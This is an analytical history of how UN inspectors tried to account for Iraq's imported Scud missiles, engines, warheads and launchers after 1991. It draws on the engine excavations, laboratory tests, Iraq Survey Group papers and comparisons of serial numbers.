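Inspectors first saw the debris in 1992, after Iraq admitted to the secret destruction. Over the next four years they verified that Iraq had destroyed a number of the weapons, but UNSCOM wrote in October 1996 that a full accounting had not been possible.

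Iraq had reached at least one of the sites before the inspectors. According to UNSCOM's October 1997 report, Iraq told UNSCOM that year that it had secretly dug up the remains of complete Iraqi-made engines in March and April 1992 and taken them away. Iraq said it had then melted them to hide its engine production from inspectors. It gave a similar explanation for why nobody could find any trace of the seven Iraqi-made missiles on its 1995 inventory.

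Iraq offered no documents to support this story, which conveniently explained away missing evidence. If it is true, the inspectors in 1992 examined only the debris that Iraqi crews had left after going through it. Iraq would also have been able to open a burial site, remove selected pieces and close it again without the inspectors learning of it for five years.

Iraq also planted evidence. It admitted that in 1992 it had scattered pieces of conventional warheads at the sites where it claimed to have destroyed 45 chemical and biological ones. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it kept using this false evidence in its declarations until February 1998. UNSCOM's charge that Iraq had "seeded, moved and removed" remnants is therefore well founded, at least for warheads. In April 1997 UNSCOM also told the Security Council that Iraq had tried to falsify evidence of how it destroyed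 its operational missiles.

Planting evidence is harder with numbered engines, because the number on a planted engine would have had to match the supplier's list. Fragments of conventional warheads look much alike, so a crew can spread the remains of ten warheads over a site and claim they came from twenty.

Removing an engine was easier, because the inspectors had left much of the debris at the sites. According to the Iraq Survey Group, a recheck of the debris in 1996 did not find two of the numbered items from 1992. Somebody may have taken them, or the searchers may have failed to recognise them. Either way, the loss was a good reason to bring the remains into UN custody.

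### The excavations of November 1996 and January 1997

By then UNSCOM had another reason to dig. In September 1996 its inspectors interviewed Iraqis about the secret destruction and established that in July 1991 Iraq had held back some missiles it was supposed to have blown up. According to UNSCOM, Iraq then said that it had kept three of them until October 1991 as reference material for making similar missiles. Engineers could plausibly want an intact missile for that purpose, but they would have had just as good a reason to keep one after October.

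The new project was meant to produce solid data on how many missiles Iraq had disposed of, especially in the secret destruction. UNSCOM arranged for a government to support the analysis at a specialised facility. UNSCOM hoped to have some major findings by mid-December, when Ekeus was due to discuss the missile count with Tariq Aziz, and final results in time for its April report.

Excavation of the buried remnants began on 6 November. The inspectors and the Iraqi representatives photographed and filmed every item, and experts from both sides made a joint first assessment at the site. This made it harder for either side to dispute later what had been dug up. By 14 November the team had moved about half the remnants to the UN's monitoring centre in Baghdad. Iraq then announced that none of the remnants could leave the country.

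A new team resumed digging in January 1997 and extended the search to the sites where Iraq said the destruction had taken place. It found four more complete engines, which Iraq had never presented to the inspectors. UNSCOM called this a two-month effort. According to a digest of press reports on the site Acamedia, a ten-member team left on 25 January after supervising excavations for three weeks, so the work presumably continued after that team left. Iraq's foreign ministry had announced the discovery of four engines by 13 January. If these were the same four, the digging after that date produced no more complete engines.

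Iraq said the discovery confirmed that it had destroyed all its banned missiles. UNSCOM said it proved that the inspectors had been right in December, when they told Aziz that Iraq had not accounted for every engine or presented them all for verification. The four wrecked engines gave some support to both claims, because they reduced the number of missiles Iraq could be hiding by up to four and showed that Iraq had not previously presented all the evidence.

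### What the different figures count

Accounts of the excavations give very different quantities because the figures refer to different things. One account, the UN news item *UN's peacekeeping efforts*, describes how the Security Council reacted when Iraq refused to release the engines.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Pieces of imported missiles that inspectors recovered | Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
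| More than 100 | Missile parts from earlier digs near Baghdad, as of January 1997 | Acamedia |
| About 80 | Those parts already in boxes for shipment | Acamedia |
| 4 | Additional complete engines from the dig that began in January 1997 | UNSCOM |
| About 130 | Engines that Iraq at first refused to release | *UN's peacekeeping efforts* |
| About 130 | Missiles whose parts went to the United States in March 1997 | Acamedia |
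| 83 | Secretly destroyed missiles whose engines UNSCOM identified | UNSCOM |

The "more than 100 parts" were probably engines or large pieces of them, since the same digest refers elsewhere to "more than 100 missile engines" that Iraq would not release.

The figure of 130 is harder to explain, because Iraq said it had destroyed only 85 imported missiles in secret. The shipment most likely also included engines from the 48 missiles that Iraq destroyed in front of inspectors in July 1991. Together the two groups total 133 missiles. Examining both groups would have made sense, because inspectors needed to be sure that Iraq had not moved the wreck of a missile from the supervised destruction and presented it again as one of the 85.

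### The dispute over sending the remains abroad

Lieutenant General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, stopped the shipment in November. Ekeus told him the next day that blocking it violated the ceasefire resolution. Iraq suggested doing the laboratory work inside the country, but Ekeus replied that Iraq lacked the necessary facilities and promised to share the results. On 16 November Rashid said the question should wait for Ekeus's next visit to Baghdad. When Ekeus came in December, Iraq still refused to allow the shipment.

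On 30 December the Security Council issued a presidential statement deploring the refusal. According to *UN's peacekeeping efforts*, the Council stressed that UNSCOM could not report that Iraq had complied without a full accounting for the missiles. But a presidential statement carries less weight than a resolution, and Ekeus complained a month later that this one had made Iraq even less cooperative. He said the Council had reminded Iraq of its obligations as if Iraq had forgotten to pay a dentist's bill, according to Acamedia.

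By late January UNSCOM and Iraq were also arguing about which country should test the parts. UNSCOM wanted to send them to the United States, and Iraq preferred Russia or France. Iraq had some reason to object to an American laboratory, since the United States had led the war against it and was saying openly that Iraq probably still had missiles.

When Ekeus returned to Baghdad in February, Aziz also asked for Iraqi personnel to take part in the investigation, which would have given Iraq influence over the tests. Ekeus refused, and Iraq gave way after long discussions. In a joint statement on 23 February, it agreed to the removal of the engine remnants for "in-depth technical assessment by the Commission", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress in Iraq-UNSCOM Missile Dispute* (1997). Ekeus said that the United States and France had offered to help and that further offers from Russia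 were under consideration.

On 8 and 9 March aircraft carried the parts through Bahrain to the United States, where a Defense Department laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama, was to examine them. Rashid had predicted on 28 February that Ekeus would acknowledge within two weeks that Iraq had accounted for its missiles. The laboratories had not started work by the end of those two weeks.

Iraq's refusal is puzzling, because the tests eventually supported most of its claim and could have helped it get sanctions lifted. UNSCOM called the refusal "a meaningless delay of four months". Iraq may have expected an American laboratory to be biased. It may also have worried about what else the tests would reveal, because UNSCOM hoped to learn from them how far Iraq had got in making its own engines.

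### Testing whether the engines were substitutes

After Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced engines, inspectors could no longer assume that each wrecked engine was a Soviet one. Iraq might have kept the reliable Soviet engines and buried its own inferior ones in their place. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Iraq-UNSCOM Dispute* (1997), the team in Huntsville would try to determine whether it had.

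Iraq had enough parts to make the suspicion serious. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that by 1996 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq had produced 80 Scud-like missiles, which cast doubt on the original count. That figure probably overstates what Iraq had built. UNSCOM reported, based on information from Iraq, about 80 assemblies of a combustion chamber and nozzle, not 80 missiles. Iraq said it had rejected more than 50 of these assemblies as unfit for a complete engine.

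However, a substitute that Iraq planned to blow up did not have to work. Iraq said it had used 16 of the assemblies in tests, which left more than 60, enough to stand in for most of the 85 missiles.

Matching serial numbers could not rule out forgery. Iraq knew the numbers on its Soviet engines, so its engineers could have stamped a genuine number on a copy. The inspectors would then have found that number on the supplier's list and counted the missile as destroyed. To detect the forgery, someone had to examine the engine itself. The metal, the welds and the marks left by machine tools would be obvious places to look for differences between a Soviet engine and an Iraqi copy.

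Laboratory tests could also show whether an engine had ever been fired, and so whether Iraq had buried a used engine in place of a working one. The Iraq Survey Group's annex mentions an engine that an Iraqi diary recorded as used in a test flight in December 1990. Its remains turned up among the secretly destroyed missiles, and tests indicated that it had never been fired and that the diary was therefore wrong.

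UNSCOM had laboratories in more than one country analyse the engines. From 17 to 21 March it held a seminar for representatives of the national laboratories that had offered to help and the experts who would supervise the work there for UNSCOM. They examined every engine and decided what each laboratory should do with it. The American laboratory began on 24 March and the French one on 7 April, according to UNSCOM. By October UNSCOM was also thanking Russia for facilities and other support. Russian help would have been particularly useful because the engines were Soviet-designed and Soviet-built.

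Dividing the work also made the findings harder to dismiss. On 26 March, two days after the American laboratory started, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said it was "highly likely" that Iraq still had an operational Scud force, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. If that laboratory alone had found that engines were missing, Iraq and its sympathisers would have been suspicious. The published result was that most of the engines were accounted for.

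### Engines from 83 of the 85 missiles

In October 1997 UNSCOM reported that it had identified engine remnants from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. It had not identified remnants from the other two, just over 2 per cent of the total.

By counting the 83 as destroyed imports, UNSCOM in effect rejected the idea that Iraq had buried copies in their place. Iraq's admitted tampering does little to weaken this conclusion. If Iraq had buried its own engines as substitutes and then dug them up in 1992, as it said it had done with some Iraqi-made engines, the inspectors would have found too few Soviet ones, but they were short by only two.

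The match is much weaker evidence of when Iraq destroyed the missiles, because a wrecked engine has no date on it. Iraq could have kept a missile in working order for several years, blown it up when inspectors came close to finding it, and buried the engine at a site it had already declared. But if inspectors recorded an engine's serial number in the debris during the 1992 inspection, Iraq must have destroyed that engine by then. This does not help date the destruction of the four complete engines that came to light only in January 1997.

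UNSCOM checked the dates Iraq gave against aerial photographs. Iraq claimed, for example, that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a photograph from that day showed no warheads at the site and no sign of destruction.

At another site, Bismayah, Iraqi officials showed inspectors where they had supposedly blown up mobile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air, so that they could find the same places in photographs from 1991. The photographs showed no destruction there in July. Iraq had coached its witnesses for years to support the false July date, but it then changed the date to October.

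A photograph can show that the ground was still undisturbed on a certain day, but not which engine was later buried there. So UNSCOM also wanted what it called a chain of custody, an account of where each item had been between the ceasefire resolution of April 1991 and its destruction. Without documents, it had to piece this together from interviews. According to UNSCOM, one of its teams suspended work in January 1997 because Iraq would not produce people who knew about the secret destruction.

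The dates could help explain why Iraq kept the missiles. If it hid them for only a few weeks, it may have panicked, but if it kept missiles and launchers together for months, it may have been trying to preserve a usable force. In September 1997 UNSCOM asked what military purpose the hidden weapons had served. In front of UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts not to discuss it.

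Iraq could also have removed valuable parts from a missile before blowing it up. The laboratory in Huntsville was also to check whether Iraq had taken out critical components that it could not make itself, according to Acamedia. One was the turbopump, which Iraq said it had never managed to produce. It had received only 35 of the 305 turbopumps it ordered abroad. If UNSCOM matched a serial number on the nozzle or the combustion chamber, Iraq could have salvaged the turbopump, and the engine would still have counted as destroyed.

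The gyroscopes were in a separate compartment of the missile, so a wrecked engine was no evidence that Iraq had destroyed them too. UNSCOM considered guidance instruments secondary as long as it had a solid account of the missiles, launchers, warheads and propellants. But foreign experts it consulted in 1998 judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, but could not make gyroscopes or even assemble them from imported parts. Imported gyroscopes would therefore have been especially useful for a home-made missile, and Iraq kept some until late 1995.

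## The missiles that could not be matched

The Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraqi papers that offer the best clues to which two missiles UNSCOM could not account for. The papers include the list of serial numbers and a note on the three missiles whose fate was in dispute.

Iraq reportedly never handed the papers to the UN, but according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), the Iraqis had discussed the contents with UN officials. The inspectors may therefore have heard the explanations without getting the list of serial numbers they needed to check them.

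Part of the note relies on the diary of an Iraqi source whom the Survey Group does not name. UNMOVIC (2004) remarked that the group had named only some of the Iraqis it questioned and had published no record of their main statements. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much the diarist was in a position to know.

### Iraq's "declaration" and its "facts"

The papers include two summary charts. The one marked "declaration" shows what Iraq told the UN. The other is marked "facts", and an Iraqi engineer told the Survey Group it was the most accurate account of the missiles. The table compares the figures Iraq gave UNSCOM with a tally of the serial numbers behind the "facts" chart.

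| What happened to the missiles | Declared to the UN | "Facts", by serial number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training or returned | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| War with Iran | 516 | 516 | 0 |
| Tests and experiments | 69 | 65 | −4 |
| Gulf War | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Destroyed in secret | 85 | 86 | +1 |
| No settled fate | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| **Total** | **819** | **819** | **0** |

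The note suggests that one of the three unplaced missiles had flown in a test and that parts of the other two were among the wreckage from the secret destruction.

If that is right, Iraq used 66 missiles in tests, secretly destroyed 88, and had 136 left at the ceasefire instead of 133. UNSCOM spent years looking for 85 engines, but there may have been 88.

Both columns total 819, so checking the sum would not have revealed these changes. The declared figures balance suspiciously well. Iraq took some of them from army documents and at least one largely from people's memories. Figures from such different sources would normally be off by a few, yet these add up to exactly the number of missiles imported. Somebody may have calculated one line by subtracting the others from 819, although the papers do not confirm this. A figure calculated that way offsets any errors in the other lines, so an inspector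 would find no discrepancy to ask about.

Iraq did not use its declaration of December 2002 to correct the figures, which still differed from those in the "facts" chart, according to the Survey Group. If Iraqi experts drew up the chart for the technical meetings of early 1998, as the group thought likely, Iraq had held better figures for almost five years by then. Officials may have feared that any correction would look like one more forced admission. They may also have thought an account that balanced was safer than a more accurate one with three missiles missing.

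### A declaration compiled from memory

Iraqi officials reportedly compiled their account of the secret destruction from more than 100 interviews, without matching serial numbers. The Survey Group thought Iraq probably should not have sent the account to the UN as its official position.

This method could go wrong in several ways. A soldier who helped blow up missiles in the summer of 1991 might remember the trucks and the explosions, but probably not a six-digit number on an engine. An interviewer could count the same missiles twice if two soldiers gave different dates for one explosion, or miss a crew's missiles altogether if nobody from that crew was available.

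Even senior officials' recollections differed from what Iraq had told UNSCOM. In 1996 Iraq said that it had kept three missiles until October 1991 so that engineers could copy them. After the invasion, Hazim Ayyubi, the former commander of the missile force, told the Survey Group that there had been two, and that Iraq had destroyed them by December 1991. Husam Muhammad Amin, who had run the National Monitoring Directorate, also spoke of two. The accounts differ by one missile, but UNSCOM's count left only two unaccounted for.

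Iraq's figure of 85 was surprisingly close to the 86 or 88 inferred from the serial numbers, considering how Iraq arrived at it. The witnesses' mistakes may have partly cancelled each other out, or the interviewers may have known in advance what total they needed.

Inspectors also needed witnesses. In March 2003 UNMOVIC told the Security Council that interviews might provide evidence where authentic documents did not turn up. Iraq had recently given UNMOVIC the names of many people who took part in the secret destruction. Inspectors who question witnesses separately can look for contradictions that officials, who need one agreed figure, have a reason to smooth over. But twelve years after the destruction, even an honest witness probably could not say which engine he had blown up.

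### Missile 853667 and the engine swap

Iraq test-flew a missile on 28 December 1990. According to the note the Survey Group published, the missile was supposed to fly with engine 878426, but engineers replaced it with the engine from missile 853667. The diary still recorded that 878426 had flown.

Engine 878426 turned up among the secretly destroyed missiles, and tests on its remains indicated that it had not been fired. So the engine was recorded as both flown and demolished, while there was no record of what happened to missile 853667. The Iraqi list now has 878426 under secret destruction.

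This could happen without anyone lying. Perhaps mechanics changed the engine shortly before the flight and the diarist recorded the number from the original plan. Anyone relying on the diary would then have crossed the wrong missile off the list and searched for one whose engine no longer existed.

The tests on the remains showed that 878426 did not fly, but could not show which engine flew instead. There is no evidence that Iraq used one of its home-made engines, four of which it flew that year, and kept the engine from 853667, though a sceptic might suspect that it did. A legible number on the wreck of the test missile could have settled the question, but the note does not mention one. Army orders dated 26 December 1990, two days before the flight, cover three warheads but do not identify them, so they cannot settle it either.

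The Survey Group appears to have accepted the swap as an explanation, since it described only the other two cases as incomplete.

### Missile 853648 and the part that disappeared

In 1992 a part associated with missile 853648 was among the debris from the secret destruction. Searchers who rechecked the debris in 1996 could not find the part, so the missile was listed as unaccounted for.

The note describes the part as a warhead with serial number 8507101, but its next entry calls the same item an engine. The Survey Group published only a partial translation of the Iraqi document, and the translator may have confused the two words.

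The 1992 sighting is good evidence that Iraq destroyed the missile if the part came from the engine, but weak evidence if it was a warhead, because Iraq could put almost any warhead on any missile. Someone would have needed an Iraqi record to connect warhead 8507101 with missile 853648, and the engine could have survived even if the warhead was in pieces.

The note also doesn't record who saw the part in 1992 or whether anyone photographed it. A clear photograph of an engine number might have been enough to settle the matter. Without one, the missile remained unmatched, even though somebody had seen it in pieces.

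If the army's papers had listed missile 853648 as fired at Iran, UNSCOM would probably have counted it as used without seeing any part of it. The two missing missiles came from the group whose engines inspectors insisted on finding.

### Missile 866417 and the illegible nozzle

The third case began with a nozzle found in the debris in 1992. Part of its serial number was illegible, and the Survey Group gives the reading as 8-2-16. Whoever examined it thought the full number might be 852016 or 8552216. The second number has one digit too many and is probably a misprint for 852216, which fits the legible digits.

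Iraq had received no missile with any of these numbers. Its last listed missile for 1984 is 841998, and its first for 1985 is 853203. If the last four digits are a running count, 852016 and 852216 would belong to missiles that the factory made between those two and sent elsewhere. The nozzle was missing by the 1996 recheck, so nobody could clean it and read the number again.

The note does not explain why anyone connected this nozzle with missile 866417. It mentions only a document from Project 144/2, which showed that engine 866417 had been there for modification. Project 144/2 was a part of the missile programme that worked on the Al Hussein. The Iraqi experts may have reasoned by elimination, since they did not know what had happened to the missile or which missile the nozzle came from.

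Missile number 866417 is a poor match for 8-2-16. If each hyphen stands for one illegible digit, the two numbers differ in two of the four legible digits. No number on the Iraqi list matches all four, but nine match three. According to the list, Iraq fired seven of those nine missiles in its two wars and used the other two in tests. If the nozzle came from one of them, Iraq's record of how it used that missile was wrong.

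Fire or an explosion could easily have distorted two digits, so missile 866417 is still possible. But if two of the four digits may be wrong, dozens of other missiles are possible too. The nozzle could also have come from one of Iraq's home-made engines, in which case it would not have had a number from the Soviet series. A laboratory might have been able to tell, but UNSCOM did not send the engine remains abroad until 1997.

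### Whether these are UNSCOM's missing two

The Survey Group judged that the accounting for missiles 853648 and 866417 was still incomplete. These may well be the two missiles that UNSCOM could not account for, since parts of both were supposedly in the debris from the secret destruction, where UNSCOM was two engines short.

This is an inference, however. UNMOVIC wrote that the group's information did not change the inspectors' accounting, and that the group, like UNSCOM and UNMOVIC itself, could not account for two of the 819 missiles. UNMOVIC did not give the serial numbers of those two.

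UNSCOM's two missing missiles may not be the same two that the Iraqi experts were missing, 853648 and 866417. The Iraqi list has 86 other missiles that Iraq destroyed in secret, while UNSCOM had 83 besides its own missing two. If the missing pair were the same in both accounts, these totals should match, but they differ by three. Engine 878426 might explain one of the three if UNSCOM had originally counted it among the tests. The other two have no obvious explanation. Anyone with both sets of serial numbers could quickly check whether the missing pairs are the same.

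Nothing the Survey Group published connects either missing missile's serial number with the two missiles that Ayyubi and Amin said Iraq had kept for copying. Engineers had handled engine 866417, but this is weak evidence of a connection because they had handled many others too.

### Why ordinary mistakes look like concealment

Two missiles out of 819 is about a quarter of one per cent. An army that lost track of one missile in every 400 would have left about this many unmatched without hiding any. The Survey Group's own annex has at least three visibly wrong serial numbers.

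Each of the problems with the Iraqi count could have had an innocent cause or a deliberate one:

| What inspectors find | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| An engine recorded as fired turns up unfired | Mechanics swapped engines before the flight | Officials invented the flight to cover a hidden missile |
| A part seen in 1992 is missing in 1996 | Scrap collectors took it, or searchers overlooked it | Officials removed it |
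| A number matches no delivered missile | Somebody misread damaged metal | Officials buried a substitute engine |
| The witnesses' total differs from the wreckage | People forgot or confused events | Officials coached the witnesses |

Serial numbers are most helpful with swaps, because a swap usually leaves two anomalies that explain each other. For example, engine 878426 had two recorded fates and missile 853667 had none. When a missile or part disappears, the inspectors have only one serial number with no evidence of destruction, which is also what they would have if Iraq had kept the item.

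Iraq's record made the innocent explanations harder to accept. It had admitted to removing engine remains from a burial site in 1992 and had coached witnesses about its launchers. The inspectors could reasonably suspect that it had removed the two lost parts too. But losing these parts made Iraq look worse, because they were evidence that it had destroyed what it said it had. Iraq would have had a motive to take them only if a closer inspection would have revealed something else, such as a home-made engine.

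The Iraq Survey Group had similar problems accounting for chemical munitions, which it blamed on poor inventory records and pilferage, among other things. It also noted that the explosions of 1991 had not destroyed everything. In February 2003, UNMOVIC examined debris at the Al Aziziyah firing range, where it was trying to account for 157 R-400 aerial bombs, and found eight that had survived. The men who blew up the bombs could have honestly reported destroying them all. If looters had then taken the remaining eight, inspectors would have been eight bombs short without knowing why.

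Even a member of the Iraqi government appears to have mistaken the gap for evidence of hidden missiles. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, a deputy prime minister who ran Iraq's military industries, told the Survey Group he had been convinced that Iraq still had two to four Scud-type missiles. He based this on a 2002 conversation with Saddam Hussein's son Qusay. Amer Rashid, whose job was to resolve the missile balance, had been pestering Qusay about the difference between Iraq's figures and UNMOVIC's, and Qusay was irritated. Huwaysh took the irritation as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

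Huwaysh did not know where any missiles were, and the Survey Group found no evidence to support him. Qusay may have just been tired of the subject. Rashid's persistence suggests that Iraq was not hiding the missiles, because he would have had little reason to keep asking about the gap if he knew it was. But this is weak evidence too, since Qusay might have kept such a secret even from Rashid.

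## Warheads, launchers, propellant and Iraqi-made engines

By the end of 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the imported missiles, but its accounting of the equipment that went with them was much less complete. About 50 warheads were never found, and inspectors could not confirm the destruction of more than 500 tonnes of propellant or establish what had happened to most of the engine parts that Iraq had made or bought. Iraq had disposed of these items in much the same months as the missiles, and with the same secrecy. The results differed mainly because the destruction left different traces, and because outsiders knew the original total for only some items.

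These gaps also cast doubt on the missile count, because a state that had destroyed all its Scuds would have had little reason to keep warheads or propellant for them.

### Digging up the warheads

Iraq declared 819 imported warheads, one for each missile, and 121 that it had built or begun to build. It said it had secretly destroyed 120 of the imported warheads and 90 of its own, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). In July 1997 Iraq and UNSCOM agreed on a new round of digging. Between August 1997 and June 1998, Iraqi crews under UN supervision searched every site where Iraq said remnants could be found.

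By February 1998 the crews had recovered more than 2,000 pieces. Experts from six countries met Iraqi officials in Baghdad that month to work out how many warheads these represented. They agreed to count nose cones for the imported warheads and for the special (chemical and biological) ones, and a particular structural ring for the Iraqi-made warheads. Both sides then arrived at practically the same number of wrecked warheads, according to the experts' report in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998).

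They still disagreed about how complete the accounting was:

| Warheads | Found, according to UNSCOM's team | Found, according to Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Special | 31–32 of 51 (61%) | 70 of 79 (88%) |
| Imported, including those converted into special warheads | 79 of 118 (67%) | 134 of 157 (85%) |
| Iraqi-made | 68 of 96 (71%) | 78 of 104 (75%) |

Iraq's percentages are higher mainly because it included warheads that UNSCOM had watched it destroy. Nobody doubted that those were gone, so including them made the doubtful remainder look smaller. Iraq also seems to have counted 16 imported warheads that UNSCOM's team had set aside because crews found them in places that did not fit Iraq's account. The 79 warheads in UNSCOM's figure, the 39 destroyed under supervision and these 16 add up to 134.

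The count had improved by June 1998, when UNSCOM could account for 43 to 45 of the 45 special warheads that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. Laboratories had found traces of nerve agent on some fragments, which started a separate dispute. UNSCOM could also account for 83 (78 per cent) of the 107 imported conventional warheads that Iraq had destroyed, secretly or under supervision. It estimated that about 25 imported warheads and about 25 Iraqi-made ones were still unaccounted for.

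UNSCOM presumed that the crews had collected everything there was to find at the declared sites, so more digging there was unlikely to account for the missing warheads. These could have been at an undeclared site, in fragments too small to recognise, or in storage.

In March 2003 Iraq offered a recount and more joint excavations, and named eight people who it said had moved and destroyed the warheads. UNMOVIC was still studying the offer and was not sure it would help.

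### The imported rings

UNSCOM had little evidence of how many warheads Iraq had built. Iraq calculated its figure of 121 by adding the warheads it said it had used to those it said it had destroyed. A total calculated this way always matches the warheads declared used or destroyed, because any warhead Iraq left out of those declarations is also missing from the total.

The experts who met in Baghdad found only one document with independent information about production. It recorded 40 Al Hussein warheads in the workshop on 16 January 1991, which did not match Iraq's other figures. The experts thought 121 was a credible output for a workshop that had run for twelve months, but they had no firm dates for the start and end of production.

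Inspectors could use the rings to set an upper limit on the number of Iraqi-made warheads. Each warhead needed one ring, and Iraq said it had imported 196 rings and had been unable to make its own. If both statements were true, Iraq could not have built more than 196 warheads. Inspectors used engines to count missiles in a similar way, but the rings gave them a maximum rather than a list of individual warheads.

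The limit was fairly weak because it was 75 higher than Iraq's declared production, so Iraq could have built dozens of extra warheads without exceeding it. The experts also suspected that Iraq had been able to make the rings itself, because it had made others by similar processes. They recommended that Iraq account for every imported ring, including the unfinished and unused ones. In its final tally, UNSCOM counted 170 to 180 of the 196 to 200 rings.

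### Warheads that Iraq listed twice

The imported warheads had serial numbers, but these were less useful than the engines' numbers. The experts found about 25 imported warheads that appeared twice in Iraq's records of what it had used and destroyed. A disproportionate share of these were special warheads.

Iraq blamed the shipping containers. It said its workshop had put some Iraqi-made chemical warheads into empty containers left over from imported warheads that the army had already used. The containers still had the old serial numbers, and all the special warheads had the same paint, so soldiers mistook the Iraqi warheads for imports and wrote down the container numbers. Iraq pointed to five warheads destroyed under UN supervision whose own numbers did not match their containers. In four of these cases, a number matched a conventional warhead that Iraq had recorded as fired at Iran.

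This could easily happen in a hurried wartime programme, but it explained only part of the problem. Iraq thought the mix-up had affected two to five of about a dozen duplicated entries for chemical warheads. Officers who had managed the stock also told the experts that they had based the inventory on the papers that came with each warhead, not on reading the containers, and the papers for imported and Iraqi-made warheads looked very different.

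If the duplicates were part of Iraq's total of 819, up to 25 other imported warheads had no recorded fate. The crews failed to find the remains of about that many imported warheads, although UNSCOM did not say they were the same ones.

The crews digging also found the remains of about ten imported warheads in areas associated with Project 144/2, Iraq's warhead workshop, although Iraq said none were left there after the Gulf War. None of the ten seemed to be in the records of the secret destruction. Iraq replied that it might have destroyed six to eight without recording them. Other warheads that Iraq had listed as imports turned out to be Iraqi-made.

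The chief Iraqi delegate, Amer Rashid, said none of this would affect the final balance of imported conventional warheads. But Iraq had already accounted for all 819 before the crews found the extra ones. Either the records also listed these warheads as having met some other fate, or Iraq had imported more than 819.

Inspectors had made a similar mistake in April 1992, when Iraq showed them 43 nose cones as proof that it had destroyed 45 special warheads. They counted the nose cones but did not check for the lead weight inside, which they later used to tell special warheads from conventional ones. Iraq eventually admitted that it had planted conventional pieces among them.

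In August 1997 pieces of special warheads turned up about a kilometre from the declared site, at a place inspectors called P3. Iraq first said that a farmer had dug them up at the declared site, carried them to P3 and reburied them. They lay two metres deep, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In February 1998 Iraq admitted that P3 was a separate destruction site, and in March it declared that it had destroyed ten chemical warheads there. By then inspectors had found 15 special warheads at P3 and thought they were probably biological. All the Iraqis who took part in the destruction had told interviewers that the special warheads were at the original site, so their testimony was unreliable even though they agreed.

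### Three accounts that add up to 819

Iraq gave at least three different accounts of what happened to the imported warheads. The Iraq Survey Group published two of them, one from Iraq's 1996 disclosure and one from a December 1997 paper by the National Monitoring Directorate. UNSCOM published a third, based on what Iraq declared in 1998.

| What happened to the imported warheads | 1996 disclosure | December 1997 paper | 1998 declarations |
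|---|---|---|---|
| War with Iran | 516 | 516 | 515 |
| Training, tests, analysis and returns | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Gulf War | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| Destroyed in secret | 119 | 118 | 120 |
| **Total** | **819** | **819** | **819** |

At most one of these accounts can be right, but all three balance. As with the missile figures, somebody may have adjusted one line to offset a change in another.

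One correction suggests that this may have happened. In 1991 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of four Al Hijara warheads, three of which Iraq had recorded as imported. At the February 1998 meeting, UNSCOM explained that only one was imported. This should have left the account of imported warheads two short of 819. The count of imported warheads destroyed under supervision did fall, from 39 to 37, but the count destroyed in secret rose from 118 to 120.

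The increase may have been innocent. The crews had just found several imported warheads that were missing from the destruction records, which gave Iraq good reason to raise the second figure. But Iraq had said there might be six to eight such warheads, and the increase was exactly the number needed to reach the total.

The Iraq Survey Group thought the December 1997 paper was factual but could not verify it. Iraq went back to the 1996 figures in its December 2002 declaration. The group concluded that nobody had ever fully reconciled the destruction of the imported and Iraqi-made warheads, because the distinction between the two had become unclear while Iraq was destroying them.

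Independent sources confirmed nearly all of the missile launches in the Gulf War, but could not show where the warheads came from. Iraq said that 87 of the 93 warheads fired were imported and six were made in Iraq. If the true figures were 80 and 13, observers abroad would have seen the same launches, but Iraq would have had seven more imported warheads left after the war.

### The launchers

The mobile launchers were much easier to account for because they were few, large and heavy, and the supplier had confirmed how many it had sold. Iraq had 14 in combat use during the Gulf War, ten of them imported and four built in Iraq. In August 1997 inspectors identified the remains of all ten imported chassis and their launching arms, but they could not identify all the other equipment that had been on the vehicles.

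UNSCOM had documents and some wreckage for the four Iraqi-made launchers, and it could check the total against the number of trailers Iraq had imported to build them. The foreign supplier confirmed that it had delivered ten of these 50-tonne trailers. Iraq had turned six into launchers, two of which never became operational. Inspectors saw three of the four unused trailers. In November 1997 Iraq said the fourth had been stolen, and UNMOVIC was still asking for it more than five years later.

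To turn a missing trailer into a launcher, Iraq would still have had to build the launching equipment. But with the trailers, the inspectors knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas they could not say which warheads were missing.

UNSCOM's figures differ on how many of the imported launchers Iraq secretly destroyed. In October 1997 UNSCOM wrote that Iraq now claimed to have destroyed four in October 1991, but in January 1999 it gave the number as five. Both figures can fit a total of ten, because UNSCOM's list of its main achievements includes six operational launchers destroyed under supervision, while the 1999 accounting has five. The sixth may have been a training launcher that the 1999 accounting lists separately. Counting it by mistake among the ten combat launchers would leave only four for the secret destruction.

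### Aerial photographs of the hiding places

Iraq first claimed that it had destroyed the launchers in July, and changed the date to October only after photographs of Bismayah disproved that claim. UNSCOM noted that the new date did not change the number of launchers destroyed. The change showed that Iraq had kept the launchers about three months longer than it had admitted.

Inspectors also used photographs to check where Iraq had hidden the warheads before destroying them. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' text of an UNSCOM briefing describes three cases:

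| Hiding place | Iraq's account | What the photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Falujah | Crews dug up ten chemical warheads and took them to Nibai on 10 July 1991 | No sign of digging on 11 July |
| Tigris Canal | Crews removed 15 biological warheads on 7 July | Crews had removed warheads about ten days earlier |
| Taji | Crews removed 30 conventional warheads from five pits and destroyed them by 17 July | Digging continued after 12 August, and crews removed more items |

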